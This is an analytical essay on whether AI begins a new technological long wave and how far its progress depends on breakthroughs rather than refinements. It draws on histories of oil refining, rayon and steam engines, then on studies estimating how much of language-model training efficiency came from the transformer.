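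Perez places AI inside the computing revolution, as a possible "third leap" after the microprocessor and the internet. She argues that AI depends on the internet and powerful chips, and that no single technology can drive a long upsurge by itself. She compares AI to plastics, which spread through every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production.

Perez's argument from dependence is not very convincing, because new revolutions build on old ones. Carnegie's steel served the railways of the previous surge, and cars were made of steel. She allows for this herself. Bessemer steel appeared midway through the railway age and later became the key material of the next surge, and early computers existed for two decades before the microprocessor. She thinks AI could similarly prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

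Others think a sixth surge has begun. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, says it is arguably already visible. Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) says that AI has its own installation phase and that this phase is nearly over.

If AI belongs to the computing wave, chips, networks and digital skills are already in place, and broad prosperity could follow within years of a financial crash and political reform. If AI began a sixth wave, two or three decades of installation would come before that prosperity. Perez thinks the distinction matters for policy because governments usually stand back early in a revolution, but new regulation and institutions are needed in the middle of one.

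They also differ on how much is left to invent. A product that arrives late in a surge spreads quickly but leaves less to invent. In Perez's example of car parts, air conditioning took 24 years to reach 90 percent of new American cars, while radial tyres, introduced 16 years later, took less than eight. Home appliances began with the refrigerator and washing machine and ended with the electric carving knife. If AI is a late product of computing, it should spread fast and then run short of important new uses. If it comes at the start of a sixth wave, it should lead to whole industries that hardly exist yet. The comparison with plastics falls in between, since plastics arrived midway through a surge and still found new uses for decades.

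The two placements are hard to tell apart by investment, because both allow a boom followed by a crash. *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, reports Perez's comment that she had never seen a golden age without a crash. Daily Maverick cites Bloomberg data showing that AI-related investment by the largest computing companies roughly doubled to nearly $1 trillion in 2026, and concludes that these companies are building for demand that does not exist.

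*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) offers better evidence on both sides. Gildea found about 200 booms that required physical construction, and three in four ended in a bust. But in past busts, builders had built ahead of paying customers, whereas Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to cover the centers already committed for the next two years. A crash is therefore quite possible, but the record of past booms is a reason to expect one even without a theory of long waves, and a crash would not show which wave AI belongs to.

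### Which year did AI start?

If AI has its own wave, dating it requires choosing an opening event. Four common candidates are the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a research field, the 2012 victory of a deep neural network in an image-recognition contest, the 2017 transformer paper and the 2022 release of ChatGPT. In Perez's first four surges, the turning-point recession began 22, 19, 15 and 21 years after the start. Adding these intervals to each candidate's date gives a rough date for a crash.

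| Start | Years elapsed by 2026 | Share of a 50-year cycle | Share if the cycle lasts 63 or 33 years | Crash 15–22 years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 140% | 111% or 212% | 1971–1978 |
| 2012 | 14 | 28% | 22% or 42% | 2027–2034 |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 14% or 27% | 2032–2039 |
| 2022 | 4 | 8% | 6% or 12% | 2037–2044 |

An analyst can thus put AI anywhere from the first tenth of its cycle to well past the end. Someone who expects a crash in 2027 can fit it to the historical pattern by starting the cycle in 2012, and someone who expects the boom to last another decade can start it in 2022.

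Perez's criteria narrow the choice a little. Her opening events make a technology commercially attractive, often long after its invention. Newcomen's steam engine, for example, came 117 years before the Rocket. This criterion counts against 1956 and probably against 2017, when the transformer was a new method for translating text. ChatGPT fits best because it showed businesses and the public what language models could do. But by the same standard, the opening event may not have happened yet, and today's AI could resemble the computers of the 1950s, which were useful but expensive and came before the microprocessor.

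## Breakthroughs and refinements in earlier technologies

AI's later progress could come from a few new methods or from many refinements of one method. Small refinements compound, so a machine that gets 5 percent better every year is about 3.4 times better after 25 years (1.05²⁵ ≈ 3.39), a larger gain than a single threefold breakthrough. The result depends heavily on the rate. Over the same 25 years, a machine becomes 2.1 times better at 3 percent a year and 5.4 times better at 7 percent.

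Most technologies improve through both breakthroughs and refinements, and the gains multiply. A threefold breakthrough and 25 years of refinement at 5 percent a year make a machine about ten times better. On a logarithmic scale, where the gains add, the breakthrough accounts for 47 percent of the improvement and the refinements for 53 percent.

### Oil refining

Crude oil contains many heavy molecules that car engines can't burn. Refiners split them into lighter ones, a step called cracking. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, compared four cracking processes introduced between 1913 and 1942.

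- The Burton process (1913) heated oil under pressure in batches. Workers had to shut the vessel down every day or so to clean it.
- The Tube and Tank process (1922) did the same job continuously.
- The Houdry process (1936) added a catalyst, a material that speeds up the reaction.
- Fluid catalytic cracking (1942) used a powdered catalyst that flows like a liquid when gas passes through it. The powder circulates between two vessels, one for cracking the oil and one for burning carbon off the catalyst.

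Enos split the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention through laboratory and pilot work to the first commercial plant. The beta phase is everything after that: larger units, advances borrowed from other industries and more skilful operation. He then measured the inputs needed for 100,000 ton-miles of transport at the end of each phase. His figures imply these changes:

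| Step | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving Burton, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Replacing it with Tube and Tank, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Replacing it with Houdry, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| Improving fluid cracking, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

Improving a process cut almost every input, while replacing it cut some and raised others. (The 50 percent rise in capital at the bottom of the table is in current dollars and probably reflects inflation, since construction costs more than doubled over those years.) Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold between 1913 and 1955. The three improvement phases in the table together cut it about 34-fold, while the two replacements raised it by 44 percent. The rest of the fall came between 1938 and 1942, when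 refiners were both improving the Houdry process and replacing it, and Enos had no figures to separate the two effects.

Costs followed the same pattern. Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* cites an estimate by Enos that costs fell by an average of 4.5 percent a year in the beta phases and 1.5 percent a year in the alpha phases. Over ten years, those rates would lower costs by 37 percent and 14 percent, respectively.

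These numbers somewhat understate the contribution of new processes. When Tube and Tank was introduced, it needed more labour than the Burton process, which engineers had been improving for nine years. By 1938 it needed half as much labour as Burton ever had. Enos's method credits that whole gain to refinement, although Tube and Tank's continuous operation may have made it possible. He also chose processes that succeeded, so the sample leaves out any that reached a first plant and then proved hard to improve.

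There is also a bias in the other direction, because the alpha phase includes years of development as well as the original idea. W. W. Odell applied for a patent on the fluidized bed in 1929, 13 years before the first commercial plant, and most of the engineering happened in the last five of those years. Much of what Enos counts as introduction was therefore refinement of an existing idea.

According to Enos's later *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid cracking was no more profitable than its competitors when it arrived in 1942. The breakthrough would therefore have been nearly invisible in the industry's profits that year. Realising its potential took fifty years of improvements, none of them as brilliant as the fluidized bed itself.

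His book *Technical Progress and Profits* divides the later history into periods. One of them, 1961 to 1966, covers the introduction of zeolites, crystalline catalysts with pores about the size of a molecule. Zeolites count as a refinement in a history of fluid cracking but would be a breakthrough in a history of catalysts. No dataset can settle what share of progress comes from breakthroughs, because the answer depends partly on how broadly one defines the technology.

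### Rayon and cellophane

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) uses thirty years of detailed cost data from Du Pont's rayon plants. Technical change explained a very high share of the rise in productivity. Minor technical changes together produced more than half of the resulting savings at most of the plants.

That share is high partly because of where the record starts. Mueller (1962), in *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product*, describes how Du Pont tried and failed to develop its own artificial silk, then acquired the viscose rayon process from a French firm in 1919. The breakthrough had happened elsewhere, before the plants' cost records began. When plants start with a working technology, almost all the progress in their records will be refinement.

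Cellophane, which Du Pont got from an associated French company, has the same history. Du Pont spent $24.4 million on cellophane research and technical development between 1924 and 1950, almost 99 percent of it after 1929. Two-thirds of the 1935 research budget went to improving the product and the process, and none went to fundamental research. But spending is a poor measure of results. A company could spend 99 percent of its money on refinement because refinement is valuable, or because cheap ideas had already produced most of the value.

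### The steam engine

In Thomas Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Each spray also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Enos dates Watt's idea to 1764 and its first commercial use to 1775.

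Later engineers, including Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, used steam at several times atmospheric pressure. They could then close the valve early in the stroke and let the steam expand, which produced more work from the same amount of coal.

Engineers compared pumping engines by their duty, the weight of water an engine could raise one foot on a fixed amount of coal. The figures below are approximate duties for the best engines of their day, in millions of pounds of water per hundredweight (112 pounds) of coal.

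| Engine | Date | Duty | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 1718 | 4.3 | |
| Newcomen type, improved by John Smeaton | 1774 | 12.5 | 2.9× |
| Watt, early | 1775 | 24 | 1.9× |
| Watt, improved | 1792 | 39 | 1.6× |
| Woolf, high pressure | 1816 | 68 | 1.7× |
| Cornish, high pressure, improved | 1834 | 149 | 2.2× |

The total gain is about 35-fold. If Watt's condenser and high-pressure steam count as the new methods, they contributed a factor of 3.3 and the refinements a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, new methods account for about one-third of the gain and refinements for two-thirds. Smeaton systematically tested the engine's proportions and had its parts made more accurately. His refinements added no new principle, but in this series they produced a larger gain than the separate condenser did when it was introduced.

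But Smeaton had taken the Newcomen design about as far as anyone would. Every stroke still cooled the cylinder, which better workmanship could not change. The one-third share for new methods understates how much the later refinements depended on them, since the engineers who doubled the duty of the Cornish engines did so by using high-pressure steam better.

Kline and Rosenberg write that electricity generation had one of the fastest rates of productivity growth in the twentieth century without any sudden major change of product or process. Power stations burned nearly seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1900 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, an improvement of about 3.5 percent a year. Starting in 1900 helps their case a little, because some of the gain came from an earlier breakthrough, the steam turbine. Charles Parsons had built his in 1884, and power stations were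 just beginning to replace piston engines with turbines in 1900.

### S-curves and smooth trends

A technology's performance often follows an S-curve. Gains are small at first, while engineers find out which parts of the design matter. They grow as each solved problem makes the next easier, then shrink as the design approaches a limit. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

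where P is performance in year t, K the ceiling, m the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling, and r the speed. Annual growth is roughly r × (1 − P/K). If r is 20 percent, a technology far below its ceiling grows at nearly 20 percent a year, and one at 90 percent of its ceiling grows at 2 percent. (The start of the curve is slow only in absolute terms. In percentage terms, growth is fastest then.)

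Performance in a field can keep improving past the ceiling of any one method if a new method replaces it in time. Suppose three methods have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each takes 15 years to approach its ceiling before the next takes over. Measured every 15 years, the best available performance will be about 10, 100 and 1,000, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and about 17 percent growth a year. With only the first method, performance would have levelled off at 10.

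In *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, the chemical engineer Ralph Landau and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg point out that a promising new process may have higher costs than the old one at first, because nobody has yet learned to run it well. They add that improved plants may already be on sale before a firm has learned to get the best out of the plant it has. These overlaps smooth the overall trend further, since the best old plants and the first new ones perform about equally well for a while.

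Transistor counts are the best-known example of a smooth trend. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its 486 chip had 1.2 million in 1989. That is nine doublings in 18 years, or one every two years. Landau and Rosenberg credit incremental improvements with taking chips from a handful of transistors to more than a million.

Chipmaking has also had some changes that look larger. They are refinements compared with the invention of the transistor, but each replaced something that had stopped working. In the 1980s chipmakers switched to a circuit design called CMOS because the older one used too much power. In 2007 Intel changed the material of the insulating layer inside the transistor because the layer had become so thin that current leaked through it. A few years later the industry began building transistors upwards from the surface of the chip instead of flat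 on it, and around 2019, after decades of development, it began printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

The industry also planned for the handovers, which partly explains the smooth line. Companies published shared roadmaps that listed the problems to solve for each generation of chips, and research on replacements started long before the old methods failed. The smooth line doesn't show what would have happened if a replacement hadn't worked, but clock speeds suggest an answer. Their rapid growth ended in the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors no longer brought a matching fall in power use, even though transistor counts kept growing.

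A smooth past trend can't show that no breakthrough was needed, because one long refinement and several well-timed replacements can produce the same trend. Telling them apart requires knowing how the underlying technology changed and whether the old method would have kept improving without that change.

### How often progress jumps

If breakthroughs usually caused large jumps, we could count the jumps instead. The research group AI Impacts tried this in a 2020 study of nearly 40 historical trends, such as ship size, bridge length, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives.

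The researchers measured each jump by extrapolating the earlier trend and calculating how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. If a metric has been growing by 2 percent a year and a new device doubles it, the jump equals 35 years of earlier progress. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the data showed it clearly.

They found ten events with large, robust jumps and another 53 with smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the atomic bomb in 1945, and a ceramic found in 1987 to superconduct at a much higher temperature than any earlier material. They also include the steamship Great Eastern, which was far larger than any earlier ship, and New York's George Washington Bridge.

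These counts probably overstate how common jumps are. The researchers asked people for examples of abrupt progress and examined many trends because someone expected to find a jump there, so a random sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer. But jumps can also go unnoticed where old records are sparse, because the data may not show whether progress took one year or thirty.

A jump is also different from a breakthrough. The Great Eastern was built mostly by applying known methods on an enormous scale, so it was a jump without much of a breakthrough. Fluid cracking was a new method, but it had no sudden effect on profits. The AI Impacts count is good evidence about how often a chosen measure moves abruptly, but weak evidence about how often progress needs a new idea.

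Measuring breakthroughs in years of progress also creates a problem for fast-moving fields. A tenfold gain equals 116 years of progress in a trend that grows 2 percent a year, but only about two years in one that triples annually. If AI is improving at anything like the second rate, a breakthrough would have to be implausibly large to reach the 100-year threshold, and one as valuable as the transformer could barely register on this measure.

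### What carries over to AI

In petroleum, rayon and steam, refinement contributed at least as much measured progress as new methods did, and usually more. These cases are much less direct evidence about AI than measurements of how AI's own past gains divide between the two. Inferring from them that AI can probably keep advancing without another transformer-scale breakthrough has three weak points.

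Landau and Rosenberg insist that small improvements become possible only after a major innovation has provided the framework for them. Without the invention of the fluidized bed, decades of improvements to it would never have happened, however large the share of progress credited to them.

Losing one breakthrough might not have mattered much, because refiners had alternatives. Enos lists four major continuous cracking processes that were introduced within a few years of 1920 and drew on similar ideas from separate inventors. Standard Oil of New Jersey and its partners developed fluid cracking to get around Houdry's patents, and a rival continuous process with its own two-vessel design followed two years later. Continuous catalytic cracking would have arrived at about the same time without the fluidized bed. AI already has the transformer, which engineers can go on improving. The history supports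 refinement as a source of progress as long as there is still room to improve.

Technologies differ greatly in how much room for improvement they have left. The best duty (fuel efficiency) of Cornish pumping engines rose rapidly until 1834, then hardly improved for about four decades. By contrast, in *FCC IS FAR FROM BEING A MATURE TECHNOLOGY*, Avidan (1992) expected fluid cracking, then fifty years old, to keep changing because refiners faced some of their toughest challenges yet. As a researcher at the oil company Mobil, he had reasons to think well of the process, but its later history supports his prediction.

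An observer in 1830 would have had trouble telling whether further progress in steam engines would come from a new breakthrough or from refining existing designs. Sadi Carnot had published the theory behind the engine's efficiency limit only six years earlier, and almost nobody had read it. AI has no comparable theory of how capable a transformer can become, since scaling laws predict loss rather than ability.

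Finally, most of the figures in this history measure how much coal, labour or oil it takes to do a job that people could already do, so they don't capture new abilities. Watt's low-pressure engine was far too heavy for its power to drive a practical locomotive, and no reduction in coal use would have changed that. High-pressure steam made engines small enough to put on wheels. The duty table shows high-pressure steam as a gain of 1.7, smaller than Smeaton's, because the table measures only pumping.

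Enos similarly notes that thermal cracking mainly increased the quantity of gasoline refiners could get from a barrel of crude, while catalytic cracking mainly improved the gasoline's quality, at a time when engine designers were learning to use high-octane fuel. He measures output in ton-miles, which accounts for fuel that carries a load further but leaves out the value of an engine that could not run on the older fuel at all.

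Similarly, a chart of prices would show rapid progress if a model became ten times cheaper to run, even if it still couldn't learn from its work as an employee does.

A technology can gain a missing ability without a breakthrough. Du Pont's first cellophane let moisture through, which the company saw as the product's greatest defect. According to Mueller, Du Pont began work on the problem in October 1924 with one researcher and a budget of $5,000 to $10,000. It was selling a moistureproof version by 1927, and by 1948 that version made up 80 percent of its cellophane sales.

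## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from the transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed measurement for language models, attributes most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. That result relies on a long extrapolation from very small models. It also differs from the histories of oil refining, rayon and steam, where improvements to existing methods contributed at least as much as new methods.

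### Why a gain can grow with scale

A compute-equivalent gain grows with scale when the new method has the larger exponent in its scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues express that growth in terms of the old method's compute. Let the old method's reducible loss (the part above the floor that no model gets below) be A × C^(−p) and the new method's B × K^(−q), where C and K are their training compute. At equal loss, the gain is C divided by K:

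gain = (A/B)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

With p/q = 0.75, the gain grows as C^0.25, so a millionfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^1.5, or about 32. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a constant gain shifts the old method's line sideways, while a growing gain changes its slope.

As a function of the new method's compute, the gain has an exponent of q/p − 1, and the same millionfold rise multiplies it by 100. The two numbers come from the same pair of lines and are easy to confuse.

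### The earlier estimate, a steady trend

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted one scaling law to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each parameter and each word of training text becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The later conference version gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, at 90 percent confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month estimate alongside two others, of about 6 and 7½ months.

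Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total improvement on this trend at about 22,000-fold. Many people attribute it to a steady supply of inventions that each save a little more compute. If they are right, nearly all of the gain came from compounding on existing methods.

Ho and colleagues assumed a steady rate of efficiency gains when they chose their formula. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so gains that grow with compute would look the same in their data as gains that grow with time. They also tried versions in which the exponents differ between architectures or change over the years. These explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in results held back from the fit, compared with 91 percent for the version they chose. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the gains came from a stream of new methods or from a few methods whose benefits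 grow with scale.

The 22,000 figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, which distorts such estimates. Correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by a factor of about ten.

Even on the steady trend, the transformer was a big step. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's summary of the Ho study, equates the transformer with almost two years of progress, or about an eightfold gain if the compute needed halves every eight months. Several of Ho's team worked at Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same study. On a logarithmic scale, those gains would be 21 and 41 percent of the total efficiency gain.

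### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach's group, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first version of its paper in November 2025 and has since revised it. The researchers began with ablations, experiments that revert one part of a model to an older design and measure how much worse it performs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, very small by current standards, and recorded how much more compute each reverted version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

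| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary signals for word position instead of fixed sine waves | 1.44× |
| A newer nonlinear function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

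No single change in the table doubled efficiency. All the ablated changes together improved it less than tenfold, and the researchers estimated from other publications that innovations they hadn't tested contributed another gain of less than tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold at small scale. The researchers were trying to explain a 22,000-fold gain, which is at least 220 times larger.

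The gains from individual components also overlapped. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by returning four components to roughly their 2017 state. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves show a gain of only 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the car it was built for. Tests that swap one part at a time therefore exaggerate what each part contributed.

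How much the parts overlap depends on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 2.7× from the retro to the modern transformer, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and a gain of 5.9× from the LSTM to the modern transformer. With either method, multiplying separately published gains will probably overestimate the total.

### From small models to 2023

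The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. They assumed the loss could not fall below 1.9. The reducible loss, the part above 1.9, fell as follows, where C is each model's own compute.

| Model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

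For the LSTM and the modern transformer, p/q is 0.067/0.093, or 0.72, so a millionfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the efficiency gain by about 48. The exponents of the two transformers are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from changes after 2017 as constant. If the small difference is real, the same millionfold increase would multiply that gain by about 1.8.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 2.5. At compute levels typical of 2017, the transformer's extrapolated efficiency gain is about 77-fold. Other estimates for that period are similar. Gundlach and colleagues report that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations.

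A researcher comparing the two designs only on the smallest models would have seen roughly an eightfold improvement. The next transformer-scale breakthrough might look just as modest in its first experiments.

For the compute of 2023, the researchers extrapolate to a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
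| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The last row includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, taken from earlier publications. That leaves about 1.3 for all the other refinements.

Chinchilla rebalancing is a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their rule made the model 5.4 times as large and the training text only 1.9 times as long. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate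 this.

With 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from Hoffmann's work gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. These formulas imply that following Kaplan's rule took about a fifth more compute than following Hoffmann's at 10²⁰ operations, and three to four times as much at 10²². Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that switching to Hoffmann's rule gave a two- to fourfold gain for large models. The 3.7-fold gain applies to developers who had followed Kaplan's rule, and nobody knows how many did.

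An earlier version of the paper gave different totals, 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025, but in both cases the two largest sources made up about 90 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, close to the current 88 percent.

These gains needed rising compute as well as new methods. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the research organisation Forethought used the earlier figures to calculate that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer's introduction, so progress after that would have been much slower still.

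### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

Suppose a company trains the same design every year, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, and increases only the compute, in line with the historical trend. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute, the model stays twice as efficient throughout, so its yearly progress is zero.

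Both measurements are correct. The models get better every year, and the LSTM would fall further behind. But readers can easily mistake a figure such as "threefold a year" for the speed at which researchers find new methods. A company could measure rapid progress against the LSTM indefinitely without finding anything that improves on its current model.

Forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, for example fourfold by threefold a year, can overestimate progress if compute stops growing. A forecaster might remove the fourfold growth in compute and keep the threefold growth in efficiency. But efficiency growth would slow too if much of it came from old changes that produce larger gains at larger scale.

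### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, training that LSTM took about 10¹⁷ operations. The figure of 3,360 applies to a transformer trained with about 10²² operations. It implies that an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ operations to match that transformer, over a hundred million times as many as any LSTM in the study received. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter criticised the earlier version for "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, but the extrapolation for the LSTM covers more than eight.

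Even the 29-fold gain seems to depend partly on extrapolation beyond the data. The LSTM's fitted curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 at around 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, several times more than the largest LSTM run used. Of the three gains, only the 7.9-fold one falls entirely within the measured range.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by a quarter, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this also changed the losses at scales they had measured, so the first test is fairer. In every variant, the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing made up most of the gain.

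A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap. The researchers tuned the size of the training steps for each architecture but took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study that used much smaller datasets. One of those settings was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole measured gap between the LSTM and the transformer. The researchers fixed this, but another poor setting with a similar effect may remain. They acknowledge that the field took years to find good settings for large transformers, and nobody has put comparable work into large LSTMs.

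Differences in depth could help explain the transformers' advantage. Every LSTM in the main comparison had one layer, while the transformers got deeper as they got wider. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at the sizes tested, but that is weak evidence about the best design at a hundred million times the compute.

Other choices probably understate the transformer's advantage. Compute-equivalent gain counts operations and ignores how long they take, so it leaves out the benefit of parallel training, which would make the gain larger if measured in time or money. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, and an LSTM carries information more easily over such short passages than over the long documents used to train later models.

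Research on other tasks gives some support for a real difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech in which the transformer's loss fell faster with scale than the LSTM's. They also cite studies in which changing the architecture or training rule hardly affected the exponents, so not every new design steepens the curve.

The biggest omission from the total is data. The researchers excluded better training text and better tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens) because estimates of their benefit are so uncertain. Published figures suggest gains of up to 3-fold from better text and about 1.7-fold from better tokenizers. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000-fold, not far from the original 22,000-fold, and reduce the share due to the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing from 88 to 74 percent.

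Epoch AI thinks data may matter much more than that. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do, and experiments that train every model on the same web text can't detect the benefit. They also can't measure post-training, the stages that turn a trained network into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Capabilities improved in the year before Epoch's review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent architecture does. (Gains after 2023 fall outside Gundlach's study altogether.)

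The transformer's advantage over the LSTM probably grows with compute, and the transformer was probably the largest single source of efficiency gains in pre-training. It is much less certain whether that advantage had reached a factor of hundreds or thousands by 2023.

### Mixture of experts and the slope of progress

Mixture of experts is the largest refinement in Gundlach's accounts, and it may also depend on scale. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store far more parameters without performing more operations per token.

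Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with a constant efficiency gain of at most twofold. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain. The team, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The gain over dense models grew with training compute as a power law, and it was larger when a model activated a smaller share of its experts. For a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts, the team predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² training operations.

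They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for any token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss with about one-seventh of the computation and did slightly better on a range of tasks. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but a single pair of models can't show a trend, so the evidence that the gain grows comes from the smaller runs.

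Other results conflict with this trend. Forethought cites an earlier study that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations, nearly three times Tian's figure with a hundredth of the compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which routing became less effective as models grew, and another in which the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts. These studies used different designs, so Tian's newer arrangement of many small experts may have removed a limit on earlier designs.

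If the gain by 2023 were 7 instead of 2, Gundlach's total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800. The transformer's share would fall from 72 to 63 percent, but the share of all scale-dependent changes would rise from 88 to 97 percent, making progress even more reliant on compute.

Evidence from finished commercial models can't yet show how much of the efficiency gain came from the transformer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated an average k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe. They then used the rise in b over time to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability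 falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

That calculation treats progress as a rise in b with k held constant, which assumes that gains don't depend on scale. The researchers acknowledge this and say they had too little data to test it. Of their three model families, the newest, Llama 3.1, has the lowest k, whereas improvements that grow with scale should raise k. This is only weak evidence against such improvements, because each estimate comes from just four models and the researchers themselves distrust the one for Llama 3.1.

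*Rethinking LLM Advancement* agrees that the transformer and mixture of experts depend on compute, but it attributes much of the progress to improvements that don't, such as rotary position signals and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the attention calculation. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. FlashAttention shortens training runs and saves energy without reducing the number of operations, so its gain on Gundlach's measure is zero.

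### Whether further progress needs a new architecture

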